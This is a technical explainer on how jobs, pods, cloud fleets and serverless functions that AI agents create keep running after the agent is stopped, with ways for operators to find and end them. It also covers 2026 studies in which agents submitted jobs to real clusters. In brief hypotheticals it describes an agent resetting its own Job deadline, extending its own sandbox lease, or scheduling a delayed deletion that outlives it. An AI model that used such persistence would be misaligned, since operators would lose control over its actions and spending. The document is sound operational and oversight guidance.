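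The Center for High Throughput Computing (CHTC) at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, whose cluster uses the HTCondor scheduler instead of Slurm, recommends agents for preparing jobs and diagnosing problems, but not for running the scientific work directly. It warns that agents can start long-running processes or query shared services repeatedly.

Arizona's policy deals with leftover jobs most directly. It allows staff to terminate an agent and any associated jobs, since stopping the agent alone may not be enough. Staff still have to work out which jobs those are. If the agent and the researcher share a username, as in *ASCEND*, it is also hard to check whether the researcher approved each submission.

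## How Kubernetes treats workloads whose creator has stopped

Kubernetes may restart programs that an agent left running on a cluster, even after someone kills them. Agents often request work through an object such as a Job or a Deployment, which specifies what should be running. The control plane keeps acting on that object until the work finishes or someone deletes the object.

### The controller loop

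Kubernetes' *Controllers* compares a controller to a thermostat. Someone sets the temperature, and the thermostat turns the heating on or off until the room matches, whether or not that person is still in the building. In Kubernetes, the setting is an object that the control plane stores. For a Job, an object that describes a task with an end, the loop works like this:

1. The agent sends the Job to the API server.
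2. The Job controller, which watches for new Jobs, asks the API server to create one or more Pods.
3. The scheduler places each Pod on a machine, where it runs.
4. When a Pod ends, the Job controller either creates another or marks the Job as finished.

The agent takes part only in the first step. The built-in controllers run inside the control plane, and if one fails, another part of the control plane can take over its work. Some controllers act outside the cluster, for example by adding machines when the cluster needs more. Pods that an agent left behind can therefore cause a controller to rent extra machines.

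### Pods, Jobs, Deployments and CronJobs

How long work lasts, and whether it comes back after someone deletes its Pods, depends on the kind of object the agent created.

| Object | If its creator vanishes | If someone deletes only its Pods |
|---|---|---|
| Bare Pod | It keeps running, and by default its containers restart whenever they exit | The work ends |
| Job | It continues until it succeeds, fails too many times or reaches a time limit | The Job controller starts new Pods |
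| Deployment | It keeps a set number of Pods running until someone changes or deletes it | Kubernetes starts new Pods |
| CronJob | It creates a new Job at each scheduled time | Any unfinished Job starts new Pods, and later Jobs start on schedule |

A bare Pod, which the agent creates directly, has no controller to replace it. It can still run indefinitely because Kubernetes' default restart policy is `Always`. If the agent itself runs in a Pod with this policy and an operator kills only the agent's process, Kubernetes starts the container again.

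Jobs do not allow the `Always` restart policy, but they retry failures. The default limit is six retries, according to *Jobs* in the Kubernetes 1.36 documentation. The delay before a retry starts at 10 seconds and doubles each time, up to six minutes. A script that crashes immediately will exhaust its retries within about 15 minutes. A script that hangs never fails, so its Job can hold a GPU indefinitely unless the Job has a time limit.

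Repeatedly deleting a Job's Pods may eventually end the Job, because the controller usually counts a terminating Pod as a failure. Deleting the Job itself is quicker.

A Deployment suits services that should always be available, such as a web server. Akamai's *A Beginner's Guide to Kubernetes (Part 4)* describes how a Deployment keeps a defined number of identical Pods running. If an agent uses one for a one-off experiment, it won't stop on its own when the experiment is over.

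A CronJob is the Kubernetes counterpart of Slurm's `scrontab`. By default, it starts each new Job even if earlier ones are still running, according to Kubernetes' *CronJob*. The `Forbid` setting skips a new run if the previous one has not finished, and `Replace` stops the unfinished run and starts the new one.

An operator who is unsure whether anyone needs a Job can suspend it instead of deleting it. Kubernetes then terminates the Job's running Pods but keeps the Job, and starts new Pods if the operator resumes it. The program loses any progress it has not saved. Suspending a CronJob prevents new runs but does not affect Jobs that have already started. Resuming it can trigger the missed runs immediately, unless the CronJob has a limit on how late a run can start.

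### What Kubernetes means by an owner

Kubernetes can delete related objects together by following owner references. An owner is another Kubernetes object, not the person or agent that made the request. For example, the owner of a Deployment's Pod is a ReplicaSet, the object that maintains the Deployment's copies of that Pod. The reference contains the ReplicaSet's name and UID (a unique identifier), but no username. To find out who made the request, an operator needs other records, such as audit logs or labels added during admission control.

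According to Kubernetes' *Owners and Dependents*, Kubernetes automatically sets owner references on objects that controllers create. A Job's Pods refer to the Job, and a CronJob's Jobs refer to the CronJob. When an agent creates a Job directly, Kubernetes does not add a reference to the agent's Pod, although the agent or an operator can add one.

An owner must be in the same namespace as its dependents or belong to the cluster as a whole. A namespace is a named division of a cluster, often for one team or project. Kubernetes' *OwnerReference* has no namespace field, so it cannot point to an object in another namespace.

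Naming an owner in a different namespace can cause Kubernetes to delete wanted work. If an agent in the namespace `agents` creates a Job in `training` and names its own Pod as the owner, Kubernetes looks for that Pod in `training`, treats it as absent, and may delete the Job while the agent is still running. Conversely, garbage collection cannot remove a cluster-wide object that names an owner inside a namespace. In both cases, Kubernetes reports an `OwnerRefInvalidNamespace` warning event.

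### How garbage collection deletes dependents

Kubernetes' *Garbage Collection* describes three ways to delete an owner. The general default is background deletion:

1. The API server deletes the owner immediately.
2. The garbage collector, which is itself a controller, finds the owner's dependents and deletes them.
3. It then deletes the dependents of those objects, and continues down the chain.

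If a dependent has several owners, it stays until all of them are gone.

Foreground deletion removes the dependents first:

1. The API server records the time of the request on the owner and marks it for foreground deletion. The owner stays visible.
2. The garbage collector deletes the dependents in its cache, its working list of objects.
3. It deletes the owner.

The owner can disappear before all its dependents do, because only dependents with `blockOwnerDeletion` set can delay the third step, and the cache may lack objects created during the deletion. An operator should therefore stop the agent first, so that it cannot create more objects, and check for leftovers afterwards.

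The third option, orphan deletion, deletes the owner object and leaves its dependents in place. Kubernetes calls these dependents orphans because their owner object is gone, even if a researcher knows about them and is responsible for them.

Jobs need extra care because deleting one does not always delete its Pods. Deleting a Job with `kubectl`, Kubernetes' command-line tool, removes both. But Kubernetes warns that a Job created directly, rather than through an object such as a CronJob, leaves its Pods behind by default. The difference is probably that `kubectl` requests the Pods' deletion, while a program that calls the API without naming a policy gets the Job's default. The control plane eventually removes these Pods, but only after they finish or fail. A cleanup program should therefore specify a deletion policy.

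### Why deletion can take time

A finalizer is a marker on an object that delays its deletion. When someone asks to delete the object, Kubernetes records the request but keeps the object until the responsible controller has done any necessary cleanup and cleared the marker.

If someone tries to delete a storage volume that a Pod is still using, Kubernetes keeps the volume in the `Terminating` state until no Pod is using it. An orphaned Pod can therefore prevent an operator from removing its storage.

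If an agent installs its own controller and that controller stops before clearing its finalizers, the affected objects can stay in `Terminating` until someone restores the controller or removes the finalizers by hand. Removing them by hand skips the cleanup, which might have included deleting a disk or machine outside the cluster.

### Limiting a Job's running time

A Job's `activeDeadlineSeconds` setting limits how long it can run. When the time is up, Kubernetes terminates all the Job's running Pods and marks the Job as failed, even if it has retries left. The `ttlSecondsAfterFinished` setting (TTL stands for "time to live") controls how long a Job remains after it succeeds or fails before Kubernetes removes it.

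If a Job with a 24-hour deadline and a one-hour TTL starts at 10:00 on Monday and then hangs, Kubernetes terminates its Pods at about 10:00 on Tuesday and can delete the Job an hour later. Without the deadline, the Job would never finish, so the TTL countdown would never begin.

The deadline has to be set on the Job itself, because the field with the same name in its Pod template limits each Pod separately. If an agent sets a one-hour limit in the template by mistake, the Job controller can treat each expired Pod as a failure and start another, so the work could continue for several hours. Suspending and resuming a Job resets its deadline, so an agent with permission to do both can extend its own work.

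A time limit enforced by the agent's software is less dependable than one set on the Job. *Agentic Orchestration of HPC Applications in Cloud* (Sochat and Milroy, 2026) describes a system in which language models write the files that define Kubernetes workloads. An ordinary program submits the files with `kubectl`, monitors the Pods and handles timeouts. The experiments allowed each application five minutes. If an operator killed that program during a run, its time limit would stop working, but Kubernetes would still enforce a deadline set on the workload itself.

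According to *KEP-592*, the Kubernetes proposal for the TTL, finished Jobs and Pods can accumulate and overload a cluster, so the TTL deletes them. But deleting the Pods also deletes the Job's logs. If the TTL is very short, an operator may lose the best evidence of what an agent's Job did.

Kubernetes' *Automatic Cleanup for Finished Jobs* explains that cluster administrators can use admission control to set a TTL on every new Job. The TTL takes effect only after a Job finishes, so administrators would also need to impose a running-time deadline to stop orphaned Jobs that are still running. Both settings can go in a CronJob's template, where they apply to each Job it creates, but the CronJob keeps creating Jobs until someone suspends or deletes it.

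### An agent's Pod that creates a Job and a CronJob

An agent runs in a bare Pod called `agent-7`, with a restart policy of `Never`. At 16:00 on Friday it creates two objects in the same namespace. The Job `train` needs one GPU for 12 hours. The CronJob `evaluate` tests the latest saved model every hour, on the hour. Neither has a time limit. An operator deletes `agent-7` at 16:20.

Without owner references to `agent-7`, only the agent's Pod disappears. The training Pod runs until about 04:00 on Saturday, and if its machine fails, the Job controller starts a replacement. `evaluate` creates its first Job at 17:00 and another every hour after that. Each evaluation Pod has an owner reference to its Job, and each of those Jobs has one to `evaluate`, but none of these references leads back to the agent.

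If the evaluation program works, finished Jobs do not pile up, because a CronJob by default keeps only its last three successful Jobs and its last failed one. If the program hangs, every run stays active, and by 09:30 on Monday there would be 65 unfinished evaluation Jobs. If each requested a GPU, the Jobs would occupy GPUs as they became free, and any Jobs without one would wait.

The operator can clean this up by deleting `evaluate` and then `train` with `kubectl`. Deleting `evaluate` also removes its Jobs and their Pods. If the operator deleted only the evaluation Pods, their Jobs would replace them.

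Now suppose that both objects have an owner reference to `agent-7`. With background deletion, the following happens at 16:20:

1. The API server deletes `agent-7`.
2. The garbage collector finds that the only owner of `train` and `evaluate` has gone, and deletes both.
3. The training Pod then has no owner, so the garbage collector deletes it too.

No evaluation runs at 17:00, but the researcher loses 20 minutes of training and would have to restart the run. If the researcher wanted the training to continue as detached work, only `evaluate` should have had the reference.

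The references take effect only when the agent's Pod is deleted. If the agent had finished on its own at 16:20, `agent-7` would have stayed in the cluster as a completed Pod, and both objects would have remained.

Using a Pod as the owner also creates a problem if Kubernetes replaces it. The new Pod has a different UID, so deleting the old one removes everything the agent had created, even though the agent is running again. Running the agent as a Job and making that Job the owner would be safer, because the Job remains when Kubernetes replaces its Pods. If the agent's Job had a TTL of one hour, Kubernetes would delete it an hour after the agent finished, and garbage collection would then remove the training and evaluation too.

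### Deleting a service account or a namespace

Programs in a Pod usually call the Kubernetes API under a service account, an identity for software. Deleting the agent's service account, like revoking a credential, leaves the objects the agent created in place, because Kubernetes does not automatically make the account their owner. In the example, the training Pod would keep running. `evaluate` would also remain, and the CronJob controller could still create Jobs from it because the controller does not use the agent's identity.

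The deletion can still disrupt some of this work. A running program that calls the API under the deleted service account should lose access, and new Pods that name that account are likely to fail to start. If the evaluation Pods use a different account, they should be unaffected.

An operator could create a service account for a single run and make it the owner of everything the run creates in the same namespace. Deleting the account would then also delete those objects.

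Deleting a namespace should remove all the Pods, Jobs, Deployments and CronJobs in it, whoever created them, although finalizers can delay this. This is a convenient way to clean up if the namespace contains only one agent's work, but in a shared namespace it would also destroy other people's work. Either way, it would delete any logs that exist only in the Pods.

Objects in other namespaces remain, as do cluster-wide objects. An agent allowed to create Jobs in three namespaces may have left some in each. Virtual machines that the agent rented directly from a cloud provider also remain, because Kubernetes has no record of them. Restricting an agent to one namespace in advance makes cleanup easier, and an administrator can cap the computing power that namespace uses.

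### Agent Sandbox's lifetime settings

Google's *Unleashing autonomous AI agents* (2025) announced Agent Sandbox as a formal project of SIG Apps, the Kubernetes community group for applications. The project provides a Kubernetes object called a Sandbox, which manages an isolated, long-running container for an agent or the code it writes.

By default, a Sandbox lasts until someone deletes it. An operator can set `shutdownTime`, a fixed date and time at which Kubernetes removes the Sandbox's Pod. According to Agent Sandbox's *Runtime API*, the `shutdownPolicy` setting determines whether Kubernetes keeps the Sandbox object and its storage (`Retain`, the default) or removes them too (`Delete`).

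Users can also request a sandbox through a SandboxClaim, which takes one from a pool prepared in advance. A claim has its own shutdown time and, like a Job, a TTL that starts only when the sandbox's work finishes.

Whether the TTL starts also depends on the restart policy. With `Never`, it starts whenever the container exits. With `OnFailure`, it starts after a successful exit but not after a crash, because a crashed container restarts. With `Always`, the default, the container restarts after every exit, so the TTL never starts. The Agent Sandbox guide to shutdown times calls the results "zombie sandboxes" and recommends setting the policy explicitly. `shutdownTime` works with all three policies.

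The shutdown time can serve as a lease if a supervisor keeps postponing it. The guide includes a Go program that sets the shutdown time on an existing claim, so a supervisor could use the same method to postpone it. As with other leases, the agent should not have permission to extend its own.

An agent can also run outside the sandbox and use it only to execute code, in which case the agent may leave the sandbox behind. The Go program in the guide sends a request to delete its sandboxes when it exits normally, but that cleanup would not run if an operator killed the program with SIGKILL. The shutdown time would still apply, because Kubernetes enforces it.

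The lifetime settings do not appear to apply to objects created outside the sandbox. When the lifetime expires, Agent Sandbox removes the Pod and its Service, the object that gives the Pod a network name. Its documentation does not mention Jobs, CronJobs or cloud machines that a program in the sandbox requested, so these will probably keep running.

Owner references can extend the cleanup to Kubernetes objects in the same namespace. If a Job names the Sandbox as its owner, deleting the Sandbox should also delete the Job. This works on expiry only if the shutdown policy is `Delete`, because under `Retain` the Sandbox object still exists and the garbage collector does not remove its dependents.

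Agent Sandbox also makes it harder for code in a sandbox to create such objects. When a Sandbox comes from a template, its Pod does not receive a service account token by default, so programs inside it cannot use that account to create Jobs. A Sandbox created without a template does not have this default. The protection also fails if an operator turns the token back on or the agent has another credential, such as a cloud access key in a file.

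## How cloud machines, fleets and serverless functions persist

An agent with a cloud access key can rent machines that don't appear in any Slurm queue or Kubernetes cluster. An ordinary EC2 instance has no end date, so it normally runs until someone stops or terminates it. Fleets and serverless functions can outlast any single machine because the cloud provider keeps launching machines or running code according to settings the agent left behind.

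### The identity a machine carries

An agent may hold temporary credentials instead of a long-lived key. According to AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials*, these last between 15 minutes and 36 hours, with a default of 12 hours. When they expire, as when a key is revoked, new requests fail, but a machine that is already running doesn't stop.

Deleting the agent's user account doesn't stop the machine either. In *AWS IAM Account Frozen*, a thread on AWS's support forum, a customer asked whether deleting a user would also delete that user's load balancers and instances. AWS replied that everything the user had created would still exist.

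If the agent attached a role from IAM (Identity and Access Management, AWS's permissions system) to the machine, that role also keeps working. Programs on the machine fetch temporary credentials for the role from the instance metadata service. AWS replaces these credentials automatically and makes new ones available at least five minutes before the old ones expire, according to its *Retrieve security credentials from instance metadata*. A role's maximum session length does not apply to credentials that an instance obtains this way, according to AWS's *IAM roles for Amazon EC2*.

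For example, an agent whose own credentials expire at 13:00 could launch an instance at 12:55 with a role that can read a company's stored files. A program on that instance could still read the files a month later. Operators can reduce this risk by restricting which roles an agent may attach to an instance.

Restricting the role's permissions afterwards can affect other machines. An instance can have only one IAM role, but many instances can share that role, and a change to its permissions applies to all of them. To change the permissions of a single machine, AWS recommends replacing its instance profile, the container that holds the role. Removing the role from the profile may not take effect for up to an hour.

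Every EC2 instance also receives an instance identity role, even if the agent attached no role of its own. Account holders cannot restrict this role with a policy. However, only a few AWS services accept it, for tasks such as updating a machine's host keys or sending security data, so it gives a leftover machine far less power than an attached role with broad permissions.

### Fleets and target capacity

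A Spot Fleet launches and manages a group of EC2 instances from a single request. Most are usually Spot Instances, which run on spare capacity and which AWS can interrupt when it needs that capacity back. A fleet can also include On-Demand Instances, which keep running until someone terminates them.

AWS's *Work with Spot Fleet* strongly discourages new use of the service because it relies on an old API that AWS does not plan to invest in further. AWS recommends EC2 Fleet or an Auto Scaling group instead. Both can also replace lost machines, so switching to them does not stop machines from outliving the agent that created them.

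The request type determines whether a fleet replaces its machines. AWS's *EC2 Fleet and Spot Fleet request types* describes three types:

- `request` asks once for the desired capacity. The fleet does not replace Spot Instances that it later loses.
- `maintain` asks for the capacity and then keeps replacing interrupted Spot Instances. This is the default.
- `instant`, available only in EC2 Fleet, asks once and returns a list of the instances that launched and the errors for those that did not.

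An agent that leaves out the type therefore gets a maintained fleet, even if it needed the machines only for a single experiment.

A fleet's target capacity is the desired amount of computing power. By default it is a number of instances, but a user can set it in virtual processors or memory instead. A target of 64 virtual processors could mean four machines with 16 processors each or 32 machines with two each, so an operator who sees only the target may not know how many machines to look for.

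The fleet launches replacements using a separate role, not the agent's key. According to *SpotFleetRequestConfigData*, AWS's reference page for the request's settings, this role must have permission to launch, terminate and tag instances on the customer's behalf. Removing those permissions should prevent new launches, but it could also stop the fleet from terminating its machines when the operator cancels the fleet.

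Some replacement is optional. If the user turns on health checks when creating a fleet, AWS checks each Spot Instance every two minutes and replaces it after three failed checks in a row, according to AWS's *Create a Spot Fleet* (2026). These checks cover the machine and the systems beneath it, so a working machine would probably pass even if its program were stuck in a loop. Another option, Capacity Rebalancing, can launch a replacement before AWS takes back an at-risk machine, which may briefly put the fleet above its target capacity.

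A fleet can also have a maximum price, but this limits hourly spending, not total spending. When the fleet reaches that hourly rate, it stops launching instances. A fleet running at a cap of $20 an hour would still cost $480 a day and $3,360 a week.

### Terminating a fleet of ten one machine at a time

In a hypothetical case, an agent requests a maintained Spot Fleet with a target of ten instances and no end date. The fleet's launch settings include a role and a start-up script that begins a data-processing task. At 15:00 an operator kills the agent and deactivates its key. The operator then finds ten unfamiliar machines and terminates one every five minutes, starting at 15:10. Spot capacity is available, and each replacement takes two minutes to start.

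1. At 15:10 the operator terminates the first machine, which leaves nine.
2. The fleet is now below its target, so it launches another machine under its own role. At 15:12 there are ten again.
3. The same thing happens after each termination. The operator terminates the last of the original machines at 15:55.
4. At 15:57 there are ten machines, all of them new.

Each replacement has the same role and runs the same start-up script. If the task saves its progress to shared storage, the new machines may continue from where the old ones stopped. Otherwise they start over, and the customer pays for the same work twice.

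If the operator terminates all ten machines at once, the fleet launches ten more because the request is still active. If AWS has no spare capacity at that moment, the replacements may appear hours later, when the operator is no longer checking.

AWS customers have had this problem without an agent involved. In *Terminated instance started again*, a customer terminated a large Spot Instance, watched it shut down and found it running again the next morning. The accepted answer suggested that a maintained fleet was the cause.

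The customer in *Can't cancel spot fleet request* had a fleet with a target of one small machine. Cancelling the Spot request terminated the machine, but a new request appeared immediately. The AWS console, the website for managing an account, listed the Spot request but not the fleet behind it. The customer eventually found the fleet's identifier in the Spot request's tags and deleted the fleet from the command line. These two accounts are unverified but match the documented behaviour of maintained fleets.

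The operator with ten machines needs to change or cancel the fleet request. When cancelling, the operator must choose whether to terminate the machines or leave them running, according to AWS's *Cancel (delete) a Spot Fleet request*. The operator has a similar choice when lowering the target capacity, according to AWS's *Modify a Spot Fleet request*.

| Operator's action | The ten running machines | Replacements |
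|---|---|---|
| Terminate each machine | All ten end | The fleet launches ten more |
| Cancel the request and terminate its instances | All ten end | None |
| Cancel the request without terminating its instances | They run until AWS interrupts them or someone terminates them | None |
| Set the target to zero and terminate the excess | All ten end | None while the target stays at zero |
| Set the target to zero but keep the excess | They run until AWS interrupts them or someone terminates them | None while the target stays at zero |

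Cancelling the fleet request with termination is the simplest choice if nobody needs the work. The request stays in the `cancelled_terminating` state until all the machines have terminated. Cancelling without termination puts the request in `cancelled_running`. Terminating the machines one by one then works, because the fleet no longer replaces them.

An operator who isn't sure whether the work is an orphan could cancel the fleet request without terminating its machines. This stops the fleet from replacing machines while the operator looks for someone responsible. But it can harm detached work, because AWS may interrupt a Spot Instance at any time, leaving the work without a replacement machine. Setting the target to zero is easier to reverse, and AWS's *ModifySpotFleetRequest* recommends it for a fleet that the customer will use again. But anyone with permission to raise the target can bring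 the fleet back, including an agent that still has working credentials.

If the agent had made a one-time request, terminating the ten machines individually would have been enough. The operator can tell the two kinds of fleet apart only by reading the request. It is best to save a copy of the request before cancelling it, because AWS deletes the request two days after its instances have terminated, according to AWS's *Spot Fleet request states*.

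Another, slower way to stop replacements is to disable the fleet's AMI (Amazon Machine Image), the stored copy of an operating system and software that it launches machines from. The fleet then can't launch new machines from that image, although existing ones keep running. This helps only if the image belongs to the operator's organisation, and it would also block any other fleet that uses the image.

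### Auto Scaling groups and other services that restart machines

An Auto Scaling group also keeps a set number of instances running, but it can raise or lower that number as demand changes. The group has its own record of what should exist, so it can replace a terminated instance as a Kubernetes Job replaces a deleted Pod.

AWS's *Why did an EC2 instance that I terminated automatically re-launch?* gives a method for finding the group responsible:

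1. Note the identifier of the instance that launched again.
2. Open the list of Auto Scaling groups in the same Region, the geographical area where AWS runs that instance.
3. Look for the identifier in each group's activity history.
4. Delete the group that launched it.

If no group matches, the operator should check Elastic Beanstalk environments, EC2 Fleets and Spot Fleets in turn. Elastic Beanstalk sets up the resources an application needs, usually including an Auto Scaling group. An agent that uses it to publish a small website may never call EC2 directly, but the machines still appear in the EC2 list.

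AWS's *Understanding unexpected charges* warns that a service may treat a terminated instance as a failure and restart it. For example, OpsWorks, an older service for managing servers, has an "auto healing" feature that does this when someone terminates one of its machines through the EC2 console. AWS therefore recommends deleting resources through the service that started them.

A load balancer mainly distributes requests among existing machines. The same page describes load balancers as keeping a minimum number of EC2 instances running, but an Auto Scaling group connected to the load balancer is more likely to do that. An operator who deletes a load balancer should still check whether machines keep appearing.

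These services also make the EC2 list harder to interpret. For example, AWS's managed databases run on EC2 instances, so an unfamiliar machine may belong to a database that the organisation needs. Terminating it because the agent was active at about the same time could cause an outage.

### Serverless functions and their triggers

In serverless computing, a customer stores code and the provider runs it on demand. The provider chooses the machine, so an operator who lists virtual machines will not find the code. The main serverless service on AWS is Lambda. Each Lambda setup has three parts, which persist in different ways.

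- The **stored function** consists of the code and its settings, including the role it uses. It stays in the account until someone deletes it, even if it never runs again.
- An **invocation** is one run of the function. It ends when the code finishes, fails or reaches its time limit.
- A **trigger** causes the next invocation. It can be a schedule, a message in a queue, a new file in storage or a request from the internet.

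Waiting for the current invocation to end doesn't stop a scheduled function from running again. If an agent scheduled a function to run every five minutes, it runs 288 times a day. If each run takes 30 seconds, a check at a random moment has a 90% chance of finding nothing running. The function uses its own role, so these runs don't depend on the agent's key.

A serverless function's time limit applies to each invocation separately. AWS raised Lambda's maximum from 5 minutes to 15 in 2018. A 15-minute limit stops a hung invocation, but a scheduled trigger can start another soon afterwards and keep doing so for years.

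The operator should remove or disable the trigger and then decide what to do with the function. Deleting only the function stops that code from running again, but the schedule may have other targets, and another function may respond to the same queue. If the operator deletes only the schedule, any other program with permission can still invoke the function.

**Queues.** A queue stores messages until a program processes them, so it can contain hours of work when the agent stops. Suppose an agent adds 10,000 messages, each of which takes a function ten minutes to process, and the account runs 100 invocations at a time. The work takes 100 rounds of ten minutes, or about 16 hours and 40 minutes, even if the agent is stopped just after it adds the last message. Emptying the queue removes the waiting work, but it also deletes any messages that other people added.

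**Schedules.** A scheduled function can launch virtual machines. An agent could write one that checks every hour whether ten machines are running and launches any that are missing. The function would replace lost machines as a maintained fleet does, but the new machines would not belong to a fleet request or Auto Scaling group. If machines return after an operator has ruled out fleets and groups, schedules and functions in every Region are the next place to look.

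**Long workflows.** A workflow service runs a series of steps and records which ones have finished. It can wait days between steps without keeping a machine or function running. A standard workflow in AWS Step Functions can last up to a year.

AWS added a similar ability to Lambda itself in December 2025. A durable function saves its progress at checkpoints, pauses, and continues in a later invocation. At launch, a durable execution could last up to a year, although each invocation within it was still limited to 15 minutes. An agent could start one on 1 March that waits until 1 June before it deletes a dataset or rents a machine. On most days in between, the operator would see no running code. AWS can change these limits, so an operator should check the current quotas before relying on them to end an agent's work.

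**Recursive invocation.** A function can cause its own next run, either directly or by creating something that triggers it. This often happens by accident when a function runs whenever a file appears in a storage folder and writes its result to the same folder, so each result triggers another run. If every run writes two files, the number of runs doubles each round and reaches 1,024 after ten doublings. The account's cap on simultaneous runs limits the rate but doesn't end the loop.

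A serverless function can trigger itself in a loop. In 2023 AWS introduced a check that stops some of these loops after roughly 16 rounds, but it covers only loops that run through certain AWS services. The check could miss a loop in which a function calls an outside website that then calls the function again. A loop that an agent creates by mistake can cost more than a forgotten virtual machine, because the amount of work can grow after the agent has stopped.

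### Built-in expiry

Most cloud expiry settings apply only if the person or agent that creates the resource turns them on. Depending on the setting, expiry ends either a request for machines or the machines themselves.

A Spot Fleet request can have an end date, `ValidUntil`, after which the fleet launches no new instances. According to AWS, a request without one remains until someone cancels it. A separate setting, `TerminateInstancesWithExpiration`, determines whether the running Spot Instances also end on that date. If the agent in the earlier example had set an end date of 18:00 on Monday but turned termination off, the fleet would stop replacing machines at 18:00, and the ten machines would keep running.

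The AWS console has a safer default, with termination at expiry already selected when someone creates a Spot Fleet. Agents generally send requests through the API or the command line, which have no such checkbox. An agent should therefore set both the end date and the termination option explicitly, and an operator should check both.

AWS's documentation is inconsistent about when an EC2 Fleet request expires if it has no end date. The reference page for creating a fleet says the request remains until someone cancels it, but the China edition of the *FleetData* page gives a default end date of seven days. One page may be outdated, or the default may differ between Regions. Setting an end date explicitly avoids relying on either page.

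A fleet's end date is also hard to use as a lease. AWS's instructions for modifying a Spot Fleet cover its capacity but not its end date, so a supervisor probably can't extend the date while the work is still needed. The supervisor could instead set no end date and cancel the fleet when nobody renews the lease, but then the fleet would keep running if the supervisor failed.

Google Cloud lets a user set a maximum run duration for a virtual machine and choose whether Google Cloud stops or deletes the machine when the time is up. The provider enforces the limit, so it works even after the agent has gone. An ordinary machine has no such limit unless someone sets one.

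Azure's closest common setting is auto-shutdown, which is also optional and stops a virtual machine at a chosen time each day. It works well for a machine that a person uses during office hours, but less well as a limit on an agent. If the shutdown time is 19:00 and an agent starts a machine at 19:05, the machine can run for almost 24 hours. Auto-shutdown also leaves the machine in the account, where someone can start it again.

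| Setting | What happens when time is up | On by default? |
|---|---|---|
| Spot Fleet end date | No new launches | No |
| Spot Fleet termination at expiry | Running Spot Instances end | Yes in the console, but it has no effect without an end date |
| EC2 Fleet end date | No new launches | AWS's pages disagree |
| Google Cloud maximum run duration | Google Cloud stops or deletes the machine | No |
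| Azure auto-shutdown | Azure stops the machine until someone starts it again | No |

Providers can change these defaults, so an organisation that relies on expiry should test it with a cheap machine. It can also reject any agent request without an end date.

### What remains billable after a machine has gone

An operator can terminate every machine an agent launched and still receive a bill, because separate resources can remain. If the operator stops an EC2 instance instead of terminating it, the instance can start again later, so AWS keeps its disk and may charge for the storage.

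| Resource | What can happen when the machine ends |
|---|---|
| Disk (an EBS volume on AWS) | AWS usually deletes it with the instance, but the agent may have set it to remain |
| Snapshot, a saved copy of a disk | It remains, even if someone also deletes the disk |
| Elastic IP address, a fixed internet address | It detaches from the machine but stays allocated to the account |
| Load balancer | It remains as a separate resource |
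| Stored files and databases | They remain and can continue to incur storage charges |
| Model endpoint | It remains until someone deletes it |

A model endpoint lets other programs send inputs to a trained model and receive its outputs. It usually needs machines that stay ready between requests. If an agent trains a model, publishes it to an endpoint for a quick test and then stops, the training job ends on its own, but the endpoint keeps running. An endpoint with GPUs could cost far more than the other resources in the table.

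AWS's *Where to shut down resources per SageMaker AI features* gives different shutdown instructions for endpoints, notebooks, pipelines, clusters and about a dozen other features of SageMaker, its machine-learning service. AWS says the list is incomplete and directs customers to its cost records to find the rest.

Deleting a snapshot can save less than an operator expects. AWS gives the example of a disk with 10 GiB of data. The first snapshot takes up 10 GiB. After 4 GiB of the data changes, a second snapshot stores only those 4 GiB and refers to the first for the other 6, so the customer pays for 14 GiB in total. Deleting the first snapshot reduces the total by only 4 GiB, to 10 GiB, because AWS has to keep the 6 GiB that the second one still uses. At the $0.05 per gigabyte per month in AWS's example, a forgotten snapshot of 10,000 gigabytes would cost $500 a month.

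If an operator disables an AWS Region because an agent was using it without permission, any resources the agent left there can become harder to remove. AWS continues to charge for them, but the customer can no longer reach them. The operator has to enable the Region again, delete the resources and then disable it.

Some charges continue even after the AWS account is closed. Reserved Instances and Savings Plans are commitments to pay for computing over a fixed term, and AWS bills for them until the term ends. Subscriptions to other companies' software through AWS Marketplace also continue until someone cancels them. An agent that only needs to run experiments does not need permission to buy any of these.

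AWS says that its billing console takes about 24 hours to update charges for active resources, so an endpoint that an agent creates may not appear there until the next day. The console also keeps showing charges from earlier in the month for machines that no longer exist. AWS provides an automated tool that lists EC2 instances, disks, fixed addresses and Auto Scaling groups across all Regions by default, without waiting for the bill, but it does not list Lambda schedules or SageMaker endpoints.

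## Experiments with agents that submit cluster work

In four studies from 2026, agents submitted jobs to real clusters. In one, a permanent service takes over each job and can retry it without the agent. In the other three, retries depend on the agent or the program that runs it. No study permanently stopped an agent and then counted what it left behind, but the studies' reports of retries, extra jobs and cancellations show how an agent could leave jobs behind.

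### Diamond Agent

Diamond Agent lets one agent use several supercomputers. According to Xie and colleagues, it handles a task as follows:

1. The agent describes a task, including the least and most computing power it could use.
2. The control service picks a machine and queue by fixed rules, submits the job and returns a durable handle, an identifier that stays valid if the agent restarts.
3. The agent can now exit. A part of the service called the Task Orchestrator monitors the job.
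4. If the job fails or waits too long in a queue, the orchestrator can submit it again, at the same site or another one, within set limits.
5. When there is a result, or a problem the orchestrator can't resolve, the service reactivates the agent with a short summary and a list of permitted next actions.

Xie and colleagues tested this with two coding agents. Claude Code, using Claude Opus 4.8, submitted a job to fine-tune an image model on one GPU. Codex, using GPT-5.5, submitted a job to a different machine. Both agents then became inactive and made no status calls until the service reactivated them, the first after 37 minutes and the second after 84. Checking every five minutes would have taken 8 and 17 calls, respectively, but these figures are calculated, not measured. Both agents came back, so the runs show that the handover can work but not what happens to a job whose agent never returns.

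A larger experiment, with 19 rounds and 83 jobs, tested only how well the service chooses where to run a job. The jobs only slept for three or five minutes. In each round, the researchers sent copies of one job to several sites and compared the service's choice with the fastest site. The service's choice was a median of 4 seconds slower than the fastest site, compared with 42 seconds for always using the same machine. The extra copies were part of the method, so they are not evidence that agents submit too many jobs.

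If the agent never returns, the orchestrator continues the task and can start new work. It can retry a failed job, give it a longer time limit, or begin the next round of a group of related jobs. For example, a job might have a four-hour limit and a policy that allows two eight-hour retries. If every attempt fails just before its limit, the task runs for almost 20 hours, even if the agent is killed at the start.

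Xie and colleagues describe limits on retries and on the computing credit a task may use, but no rule for ending a task when nobody collects the result. They leave limits on cumulative use to future work. The orchestrator runs the job, but a person still has to decide whether anyone wants it. The orchestrator could email the user when a result has gone uncollected for a day, and cancel any remaining attempts if there is no reply.

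The agent can cancel a task through the service. The service stores the scheduler's identifier for each attempt, so it should be able to find every attempt. But Xie and colleagues do not say whether cancelling a group cancels every job in it, or what happens if a cancellation request arrives while the orchestrator is submitting a retry.

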